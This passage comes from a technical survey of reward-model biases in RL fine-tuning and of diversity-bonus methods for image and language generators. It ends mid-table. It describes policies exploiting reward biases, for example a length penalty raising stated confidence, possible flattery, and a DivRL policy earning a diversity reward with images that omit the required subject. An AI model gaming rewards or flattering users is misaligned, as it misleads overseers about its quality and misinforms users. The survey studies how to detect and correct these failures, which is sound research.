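To test this, they used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. AUROC in the table is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended trivia questions.

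| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

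Hedges and explanations take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them even if the reward model does not favour confident answers. The experiment therefore does not show that a bias towards confidence in the reward model was responsible. A run with the length penalty as the only reward would help separate the two explanations. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's length bias. Fein and colleagues had found that recent Skywork models already scored verbose answers to mathematics problems lower, so the penalty may have strengthened a bias against length instead of removing a bias towards it.

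### Two features and a fixed KL budget

A small example shows when substitution should occur. Suppose that answers differ only in length and confidence, and that neither affects quality. Both features follow a normal distribution under the reference model, measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward is

r = 2 × length + 1 × confidence.

For a linear reward like this, Lamparth and colleagues show that the target distribution keeps the reference model's spread and moves only its average. If the two features are uncorrelated, each feature's average moves by its reward weight divided by β. At β = 1, answers become 2 standard deviations longer and 1 standard deviation more confident. The KL divergence from the reference model is half the sum of the squared shifts, (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

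If the developer removes the length term and keeps β the same, length returns to 0 and confidence stays at 1, so the policy doesn't substitute confidence for length. But the KL divergence falls from 2.5 to 0.5. If the developer then lowers β until the divergence is 2.5 again, all of the divergence comes from confidence, which rises to √5, or about 2.24.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can unintentionally keep the KL budget fixed. In this example, removing the length term lowers the reward's standard deviation from √5 to 1. With large groups, dividing by this smaller number magnifies the remaining differences in confidence by exactly enough to restore the old KL divergence.

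Correlations between the features also matter. The table gives the average confidence of the policy, starting from β = 1 in each row.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Before correction | After, same β | After, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.65 |

At a fixed β, confidence rises only if length and confidence are negatively correlated. The reference model's longer answers are then less confident, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. The change in confidence equals minus the correlation times the weight removed, divided by β, and doesn't depend on the weight the reward model gives confidence. The row with a negative correlation resembles the GRPO experiment, where confidence stayed at its original level without the penalty and rose when the penalty was added. At a fixed KL divergence,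 confidence rises in every row, because it is the only thing still rewarded.

A realistic reward also includes quality. If the uncorrelated example had a third term, 1 × quality, removing the length term at a fixed KL divergence would raise confidence and quality from 1 to 1.73 each. A policy can therefore substitute one bias for another while the quality of its responses also improves.

Flattering answers may also tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it did not measurably do so in their GRPO runs.

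### What a benchmark can miss

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even with perfect quality labels. Their proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, and a correction that removes the length term. The three features are uncorrelated in the fixed set of answers. Developers then train policies from four reference models whose answers have different correlations between the features. With β = 1, removing the length term changes each policy as follows.

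| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives the same result in all four cases because the same reward model scores the same answers. Lamparth and colleagues count any shift in another spurious feature as substitution if quality does not improve, so the label also covers the third row, where the policy's answers become less confident as well as shorter.

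The proof holds only if the benchmark's answers are distributed differently from the reference model's. If they came from the reference model, one could weight each answer by exp(r/β) to predict the trained policy's averages. That prediction is unreliable when training moves the policy to answers the reference model rarely gives.

A second theorem shows that it is enough to measure true quality and every spurious feature on two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are hard to obtain. The theory also assumes that training reaches the target distribution and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues note that some features violate the second assumption. For example, a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks.

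They tested a published length correction that subtracts the trend of reward against length. As in Fein and colleagues' test of a statistical correction, the correlation between reward and length nearly vanished across pooled AlpacaEval prompts but not among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The accuracy of GSM8K answers selected with one reward model fell by 3.6 points. The test did not track other features, so these results may reflect overcorrection or substitution.

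Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that trained policies had improved but did not measure whether other spurious features had shifted.

### Measuring a bias with controlled rewrites

Measuring several biases requires a way to vary one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting appear in both.

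Each feature had 100 such pairs, with three human judgements per pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. On average, their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people.

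The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs. Judging a reward model only by how often it favours a feature would miss this disagreement.

The training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The rewrites may explain part of the difference, because they make a feature easier for people to notice than it is in ordinary answers.

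### Training on flipped pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues correct the biases by adding training examples. They take a pair from the preference data in which neither answer has a given feature, such as jargon, rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and keep that answer labelled as rejected. The feature then appears more often in rejected answers. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples.

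Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. The results differ by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

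Only the first two improvements are clearly larger than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and lists to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. In the flipped pairs, the losing answer always has the feature, so training on them teaches the reward model to penalise the feature even where people don't dislike it. The losing answer was also already worse before the rewrite, so the reward model can often rank a pair correctly without learning anything about the feature.

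Each version of the reward model was trained to correct one bias, and results are reported only for that bias. The results therefore cannot show whether correcting for jargon, for example, made the reward model more favourable to lists.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models is a way to reduce errors that nobody has identified. It helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula for the variance of the averaged error:

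σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five reward models and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 68%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 60%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

Measuring disagreement among the reward models doesn't reveal an error they all share. If three of them give a flattering answer 2 points, the answer may be worth 2, or it may be worth 1 and all three overrate it by 1. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about the answer's quality.

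Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found that policies trained on ensembles learn errors that the reward models share. They averaged the scores of five reward models whose base language models were pretrained with different random seeds. This worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed, and both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model. But a chat policy still came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. The individual reward models also gave higher scores to these features, so averaging could not remove the bias.

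*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a proof that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy approaches the one implied by their average reward, so it still inherits any bias the models share. In Afrin and Shihab's main test, reward models selected among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Five other, more elaborate ways of choosing or combining the scores did no better than the plain average. The model that produced the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

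Combining reward models with opposite biases can work better than this because their errors offset each other, as the errors of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP partly did for image brightness and colour. Any bias the models share would remain.

### A new style can be as narrow as the old one

None of these studies measured how varied a trained policy's outputs were, so the consequence for mode collapse is an inference. The two-feature example can't show it either, because its policies keep the reference model's spread. Consider instead four styles of answer that are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. The reward model overrates the long style by 0.3 and the confident style by 0.2. With β = 0.05, the target distribution is:

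| Style | No correction | Length bias removed | Both biases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 87.7% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Confident | 11.9% | 94.8% | 25% |
| Flattering | 0.2% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Plain | 0.2% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Effective number of styles | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |

Removing the length bias completely makes the policy slightly narrower. The policy would fully pass a test for length bias, even though nearly every answer would now be in the confident style. Here the shift occurs without any change in β, because an answer can have only one style, so the share that the long style loses must go to other styles.

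A lower bias score is therefore not evidence that variety has returned. Tracking the averages of several features would catch the shift from long answers to confident ones, but Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that averages can miss other changes in a distribution. A loss of variety can be one of these changes, so detecting it requires measuring diversity directly.

### Correcting several biases and measuring again

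In the example with four styles, correcting both biases restores all the variety. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected three biases jointly by pooling 500 flipped pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Disagreement with people fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. These reductions were about the same as with separate corrections for length and jargon, and somewhat smaller for vagueness. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. The three corrections evidently did not undo one another. But the reported results do not cover lists or sycophancy, and a bias toward one of these might have strengthened instead. They also did not train a policy on the corrected reward.

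Verbosity and sycophancy both fell in the policies trained with BiasReducer, so neither replaced the other. This provides some of the missing evidence, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

One recommendation is to test every correction on outputs that the reward has selected, either through a short training run or by choosing the highest-reward answer from several produced by a fixed model. Developers would compare the original and corrected rewards, track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with a reference model from a different family. They would also report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards, since a change in scale alone can change the policy.

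The size of a bias can depend on which answers one examines. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the reward curves upwards with a spurious feature. On answers typical of the reference model, the estimated weight on that feature is 1.0. On answers with much less of the feature, the estimate is −1.4, so a correction based on those answers would increase the reward for it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a related change in real training, where their reward models agreed less and less about which of the policy's answers were best as the policy moved away from its starting point. An estimate made before training may therefore be wrong for the policy that training produces. Repeating the estimate during training would let developers adjust the correction, but none of these studies tests a policy trained in that way.

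## Paying the policy for outputs that differ from one another

The corrections in the last three sections are meant to make the reward model's score more accurate. Another group of methods leaves the score and its biases unchanged and adds a term that rewards variety. These methods are based on the assumption that scoring outputs one at a time cannot capture the value of a varied set, however accurate the scores are.

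### Why one score per output is not enough

If two pictures both have a reward of 1, a policy that always produces the first gets an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that alternates between them. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so alternating cannot raise it. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) had already made this point about image generators. It computed some rewards on a whole batch of images and applied the result to each image.

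A term that is not linear can favour the mixture. One example is the chance that two outputs differ, 1 − Σπ(y)². If the objective is the average reward plus c times this chance, then differentiating with respect to π(y) gives, up to a constant,

effective reward(y) = r(y) − 2cπ(y).

An output receives less reward as it becomes more common. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a general form of this construction in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, with a term that penalises departures from the pretrained model's distribution. Compared with baselines that use a KL penalty, their method reached the same peak reward and increased diversity by up to 29%, with no more drift from the pretrained model.

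The ordinary KL penalty is also non-linear, and its effective reward contains −β log π(y). But the penalty treats two near-identical pictures as separate outputs. Most of the methods below add a measure of how similar outputs are. MARA doesn't need one because it uses the reference model's probabilities.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for small clusters

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, start from an equation for how training shifts probability between kinds of picture. If w is a kind's share of the policy's output, then

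rate of change of w = w × (the kind's average reward − the policy's average reward).

If one kind of image gets even a slightly higher reward than the others, the policy produces it more and more often until it produces nothing else. DiverseGRPO therefore adds a bonus that depends on how common each kind is among the images generated for a prompt.

The method first measures the distance d between every two images with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. It converts each distance into an affinity, exp(−d²/2σ²), which is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for very different ones. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of the rescaled affinity matrix to divide the images into clusters. If a group has N images and an image's cluster has n, then

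reward = quality score + 0.7 × √(N/n).

If a group of eight images forms clusters of six and two, the square root is √(8/6) ≈ 1.15 for the six and √(8/2) = 2 for the two. With a weight of 0.7, each image in the small cluster therefore earns 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59 more. If all eight have the same quality score, GRPO's normalisation gives the six an advantage of −0.58 and the two an advantage of 1.73. Any other positive weight would give the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it, so the weight matters only when the images also differ in quality.

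N/n estimates 1/w, so the reward for a kind with quality r is r + 0.7/√w. The shares stop changing when this reward is the same for all kinds. Two kinds settle at about 55% and 45% if their quality differs by 0.1, and at 84% and 16% if it differs by 1. Without the bonus or a KL penalty, the better kind would make up all the outputs in both cases.

The bonus's practical strength depends on the scale of the quality score. The trained policies have PickScores of about 0.88. If training adds the bonus to scores on that scale, a gap of 0.59 in the bonus would outweigh almost any difference in quality within a group. Since the policies' quality roughly matched the baseline's, the implementation may rescale one of the terms.

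### A penalty on the first denoising steps

The second part of DiverseGRPO examines when, during denoising, the content of an image is determined. In its experiment, sets of images shared their first few steps and then separated. The more steps they shared, the more alike the images were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity.

The usual KL penalty is weakest in the noisiest steps because it divides the squared distance between the two models' predictions by twice the variance of the added noise. In Flow-GRPO, that variance is proportional to t/(1 − t), where t is the noise level. With steps of equal size, the same difference in predictions incurs a penalty one-ninth as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5.

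DiverseGRPO removes the variance from the formula, which leaves half the squared distance. It applies this penalty only to the first four steps. Training uses ten steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six for FLUX, so the "early" penalty covers two thirds of the steps on FLUX.

The table compares DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features in two sets of pictures. Here it measures how far the trained policy's pictures have moved from the original generator's.

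| Generator and reward | DreamSim diversity, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim diversity, DiverseGRPO | FID, Flow-GRPO | FID, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Diversity was 14% to 19% higher with DiverseGRPO than with the Flow-GRPO baseline, and the quality scores were all slightly higher too, so DiverseGRPO did not gain variety by training less. However, Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the baseline because it slowed the rise in quality. The early penalty raised diversity even without the bonus, and adding the bonus raised it further, but these tests don't show how much an ordinary KL penalty would have raised it.

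The bonus also compares only images made for the same prompt. Eight portraits with different poses and camera angles could fall into several clusters yet all have the glossy finish that HPS-v2.1 overrates. DiverseGRPO can therefore restore diversity within prompts while a biased reward keeps removing diversity across prompts. Its experiments do not measure the two separately.

### GARDO: weighting the advantage

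A diversity bonus added to the reward can make up for poor quality. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) avoids this by scaling the advantage instead. It embeds each image with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and multiplies positive advantages by the image's cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

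Suppose two images both have an advantage of 1. The first has a near-copy at a distance of 0.05, and the second's nearest neighbour is 0.4 away. Their new advantages are 0.05 and 0.4, so training reinforces the second eight times as strongly.

This factor differs from DiverseGRPO's bonus in two ways. If the two images in the small cluster are near-copies of each other, GARDO gives them as little credit as the other six. GARDO also favours variety only among images that score above the group's average, so if all eight images have the same reward, the factor has no effect because all the advantages are zero.

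GARDO also restricts the KL penalty to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the trained reward, then subtracts the average of the same share on two other reward models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the trained reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores 0.70. GARDO penalizes only the highest-scoring images, about 10% of the batch. This can catch an exploit of one reward model, but it will miss a bias that all three share.

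GARDO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, which loosens the constraint keeping the policy close to the original model. If every output were penalised and each round of training reached its target, two rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r/β), the same as one round with half the β.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and kept HPSv3 as a held-out reward. The GRPO run with a KL penalty and both GARDO runs did not divide by the standard deviation.

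| Policy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence in this section that a diversity term works. They differ only in the diversity factor and have the same GenEval score. The factor raised diversity above its starting level and improved HPSv3. It had a smaller effect on a text-rendering task, where it raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60.

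### DRIFT and its invariance theorem

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes DRIFT, which combines a diversity reward with two changes to how images are sampled during training. DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a closely grouped half to remove reward outliers. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps. Adding this noise during training increased diversity by 3% to 15% at the same reward, but adding it only when generating the final images had no noticeable effect.

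The diversity reward uses a standard technique called potential-based shaping. At each denoising step, the policy earns the change in diversity from one half-finished image to the next:

bonus at a step = γ × diversity after the step − diversity before it,

where γ is a discount factor. When these bonuses are discounted and summed over all T steps, the intermediate terms cancel. If the starting noise counts as having zero diversity, all that remains is γᵀ times the finished image's diversity, meaning its dissimilarity to the rest of the group. The method never has to measure a half-finished image.

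The paper also includes a theorem that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that can't be right for the bonus as used. If two finished images have equal rewards, the bonus gives the more unusual one a higher total. The standard result holds when the potential has the same value at every end point, but here the end points are the finished images, and the bonus is designed to differ between them. If the theorem did apply, the bonus could not change the collapsed optimum that the method is meant to avoid.

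### Policy entropy and perceptual entropy

An entropy bonus does nothing useful in a flow model, because the noise schedule keeps policy entropy constant. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* derives this from the entropy of a single denoising step. If the step adds noise with variance σ²Δt in D dimensions, its entropy is

(D/2) × (1 + log(2πσ²Δt)).

The network's prediction does not appear in this formula, and it is all that training changes.

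A step can start from either −3 or 3. One policy moves −3 to −10 and 3 to 10, and another moves both points to 5. Each policy then adds noise with a variance of 1. The second policy has lost one of its two kinds of output, but the entropy of the step is the same under both policies.

In the paper's derivation, each update moves the policy towards its previous distribution multiplied by exp(advantage). Repeating this multiplication many times concentrates the policy even if each update is small. This explains the loss of diversity more simply than the "mode-seeking" reverse KL divergence, which the paper blames. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the mode-seeking intuition doesn't carry over to a flexible policy.

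The paper replaces policy entropy with perceptual entropy. At each step, the method converts the network's predicted mean and the noisy sample into images and embeds them. Perceptual entropy is, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the two embeddings divided by 2σ²Δt. It is high when the added noise changes features the encoder captures. Unlike the other measures, it compares each sample with its own mean rather than with other images, so it measures diversity only indirectly.

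The first of the paper's two remedies, Perc-EC, adds λ times this quantity to each image's reward. The second, Perc-VC, penalises the divergence between the perceptual distribution and the generator's ordinary one. In practice, it adds the same term as Perc-EC plus λ times the sample's ordinary log-probability. This extra term averages to a constant because ordinary policy entropy is constant, so the two remedies favour the same policies on average. The extra term mainly adjusts for the amount of noise drawn for each image.

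The next table shows results for FLUX trained on PickScore, with perceptual entropy computed using PickScore's own encoder. Diversity is the average distance between 100 images for the same prompt, measured by two other encoders.

| Policy | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
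| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 1.335 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With the weaker setting, Perc-VC kept at least as much variety as the KL penalty and still reached a higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO. With λ at 0.10, both methods produced more variety than the original FLUX. The extra computation made each iteration 1% to 3% longer.

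More than half of Perc-EC's gain in diversity may come from noise in the reward rather than from perceptual entropy. When ordinary policy entropy replaced perceptual entropy, DINO diversity still reached 0.61, compared with 0.54 for Flow-GRPO and 0.66 for the full method. For a single image, ordinary entropy measures only how much noise was drawn to generate it, so adding it to the reward makes the PickScore signal noisier.

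### Rewards for whole sets of images

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the score for single images with the negative of FID, this time measured against real photographs. A generator that produces only one excellent picture of each animal has a poor FID, because the features of its pictures vary less than those of the photographs.

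A reliable FID usually takes about 50,000 images, and a single score for all of them would give the policy very little to learn from. The method therefore keeps a set of 5,000 generated images and replaces 50 at random with new images of the same classes. It recomputes FID for the altered set and uses the result as the reward for all 50. It repeats this with other batches of 50 and updates the policy only on the best quarter. Every ten steps it regenerates the full set with the current policy.

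The test used SiT, a generator that takes one of ImageNet's object classes instead of a text prompt. FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77. A similar distance computed with a different network, DINOv2, fell from 230 to 165, so the policy had not simply learned to exploit the features used in training. The same generator trained on ImageReward produced near-identical pictures with odd rainbow patterns, and its FID rose to 34.26. The improvement depended on adding noise during sampling, and FID barely improved with the faster deterministic sampler that developers usually prefer.

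This reward requires a set of real images with the desired variety, and it treats that set's distribution as correct. ImageNet provides such a set for its classes, but nobody has comparable sets for every prompt a user might type.

### DARLING: a learned judge of difference

Rewarding a language model for diverse outputs requires a measure of difference that ignores wording. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human annotations to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, gives each response a diversity equal to the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from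 all the others and have a diversity of 1.

DARLING multiplies the reward model's score by this number and then subtracts the group's average. It multiplies rather than adds because the two quantities have different scales, so one could dominate the sum. But multiplication favors more common responses when scores are negative. A response that scores −2 gets −0.6 if its diversity is 0.3 and −1.8 if its diversity is 0.9. As with inverse probability scaling, a developer has to shift such scores above zero first or choose a reward model whose scores are positive.

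Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. AlpacaEval measures quality as a win rate adjusted for length, and NoveltyBench counts distinct answers to the same prompt.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | AlpacaEval, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
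| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely responses | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING produced more varied and higher-quality responses than GRPO. The researchers suggest that varied responses help the policy explore and so find better ones. The third row supports measuring variety by meaning, because rewarding unlikely text increased variety much less and lowered quality. DARLING also outperformed GRPO in competition mathematics, both with a single attempt and with several.

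### DRA-GRPO: dividing by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, use embeddings instead of a trained classifier. They divide each response's reward by the sum of its cosine similarities to every response in the group, including itself. This is the same idea as Shekhawat and colleagues' density scaling, but cosine similarities between answers to the same question are rarely close to zero, so even very different answers add to the sum.

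The researchers describe the division as inverse propensity scoring, which would make every kind of good answer count equally. In the group of eight, the division only partly achieves this. Suppose outputs have a similarity of 0.9 within a cluster and 0.3 across clusters. The sum is then 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.1 for each output in the cluster of six, and 1 + 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.7 for each output in the cluster of two. Each output in the small cluster therefore gets 1.65 times the weight of one in the large cluster, but it would need 3 times the weight for the two clusters to have equal totals.

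The table applies all five measures to this group, taking DRIFT's dissimilarity as the average distance to the other outputs.

| Method | Each of the six | Each of the two | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseGRPO | 1.15 | 2.00 | Multiplied by 0.7 and added to the reward |
| DRIFT | 0.27 | 0.61 | Normalised separately and added to the advantage |
| GARDO | 0.10 | 0.10 | Multiplies positive advantages |
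| DARLING | 0.29 | 0.86 | Multiplies the reward |
| DRA-GRPO | 0.16 | 0.27 | Multiplies the reward |

Chen and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 58.2%, which was 1.9 points higher than with GRPO and 2.2 points higher than with Dr. GRPO, a variant. With a stronger model of 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.1%. These gains are modest and don't show whether the policies kept more strategies.

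### Variation that nobody wants

A policy can earn a diversity bonus for differences that don't matter. DRA-GRPO gives the example of two correct solutions to the same problem, with nearly equal rewards of 2.782 and 2.855. One is written as thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, and the other defines its notation and ends with a check of the work. The solutions differ in presentation, but may not count as two strategies under Yu and colleagues' definition.

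A trained classifier does not fully solve this. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning, Llama 70B's answer was "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, its answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. These are more varied, but each included several lines of reasoning that the user had asked it to leave out. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

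In image generators, the unwanted variation can be images that fail at the task. In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to place a given subject, such as a particular dog, in new scenes and poses. They first rewarded only a difference in structure from the reference picture, and the policy learned to earn this reward with random images that no longer showed the subject.

To correct this, a second stage of training subtracted 5 × (0.5 − s)² from the reward only when the similarity s to the subject fell below 0.5. An image with a similarity of 0.3, for example, lost 0.2. Identity recovered to slightly above its original level, and the policy kept about two thirds of its gain on the diversity measure used in training.

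The other methods have safeguards too. GARDO's factor does not apply to images with below-average rewards, and DRIFT caps its bonus because poor images tend to be outliers. DiverseGRPO's square root only reduces the problem. A single garbled picture in a group of eight would get a bonus of 2.83, while the other seven would get 1.07 each. Even the threshold and GARDO's rule rely on a score to identify bad outputs, so if that score is biased, they let through the bad outputs it overrates.

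### Kinds of output that no longer appear

Bao and colleagues object that a shaped reward can only reweight samples that the policy still generates. A bonus can't reinforce a kind of picture that is missing from the sampled group. If a policy produces that kind of picture 1% of the time, a group of 24 contains at least one in 21% of cases. If the policy produces it once in 10,000 samples, this falls to 0.24%.

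These methods can reward a rare kind of output before it disappears. At step 720 of one DiverseGRPO run, the policy produced a rare side view of an elephant. The clustering gave that image a larger bonus, and the policy continued to produce side views later in training. In a small test problem, the reference model produced one high-reward cluster a tenth as often as the others. GARDO found this cluster, which ordinary training missed.

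A method can also make rare outputs appear more often during training, as DRIFT does by adding noise to the prompt embedding and E²PO does by altering prompts. Neither approach helps much once a policy has collapsed, because its groups contain almost nothing unusual to reward. A method that depends on comparing a group's members would then reward tiny differences. Spectral clustering, for example, will divide even eight near-identical images if set to produce two clusters.

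### The same embedding as reward and yardstick

Researchers often measure diversity with the same network that computes the diversity bonus, or with a similar one. DiverseGRPO clusters images by DreamSim distance and reports DreamSim diversity as its main result. GARDO trains on distances between DINOv3 embeddings and measures diversity with the same distances. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one that counts distinct answers in NoveltyBench. A policy could score well on these measures by exploiting the encoder, just as it exploits a reward model.

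DRIFT's results show how much the choice can matter. Its diversity reward uses DreamSim, so the paper also reports three measures not used in training. The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different images, and recall measures how much of the original generator's range the policy still covers. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore, and its last column gives the share of GRPO's loss of diversity that DRIFT avoided.

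| Measure | Before training | GRPO | DRIFT | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 52% |
| CLIP diversity | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 20% |
| Vendi Score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 19% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 12% |

Variety improved on every measure, so the gain is real, but it looks more than twice as large on DreamSim as on the others. In the same tests, GARDO and DiverseGRPO beat GRPO with a KL penalty on DreamSim and CLIP diversity but had lower Vendi Scores and recall. They had also reached higher rewards, which may partly explain the lower scores.

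DivRL kept less of its gain on measures not used in training. With the identity threshold in place, about a third of the gain remained when it was measured with DINO features instead of the features used in training. The gain disappeared when it was measured by the overlap between the subject's outlines in the reference and generated pictures.

The perceptual entropy experiments give a more favourable answer because they include the same method with two encoders. The table shows the Vendi Score for Perc-EC at λ = 0.10, computed from each kind of feature. PickScore's encoder is a tuned version of CLIP.

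| Encoder used in training | Vendi Score, DINO features | Vendi Score, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
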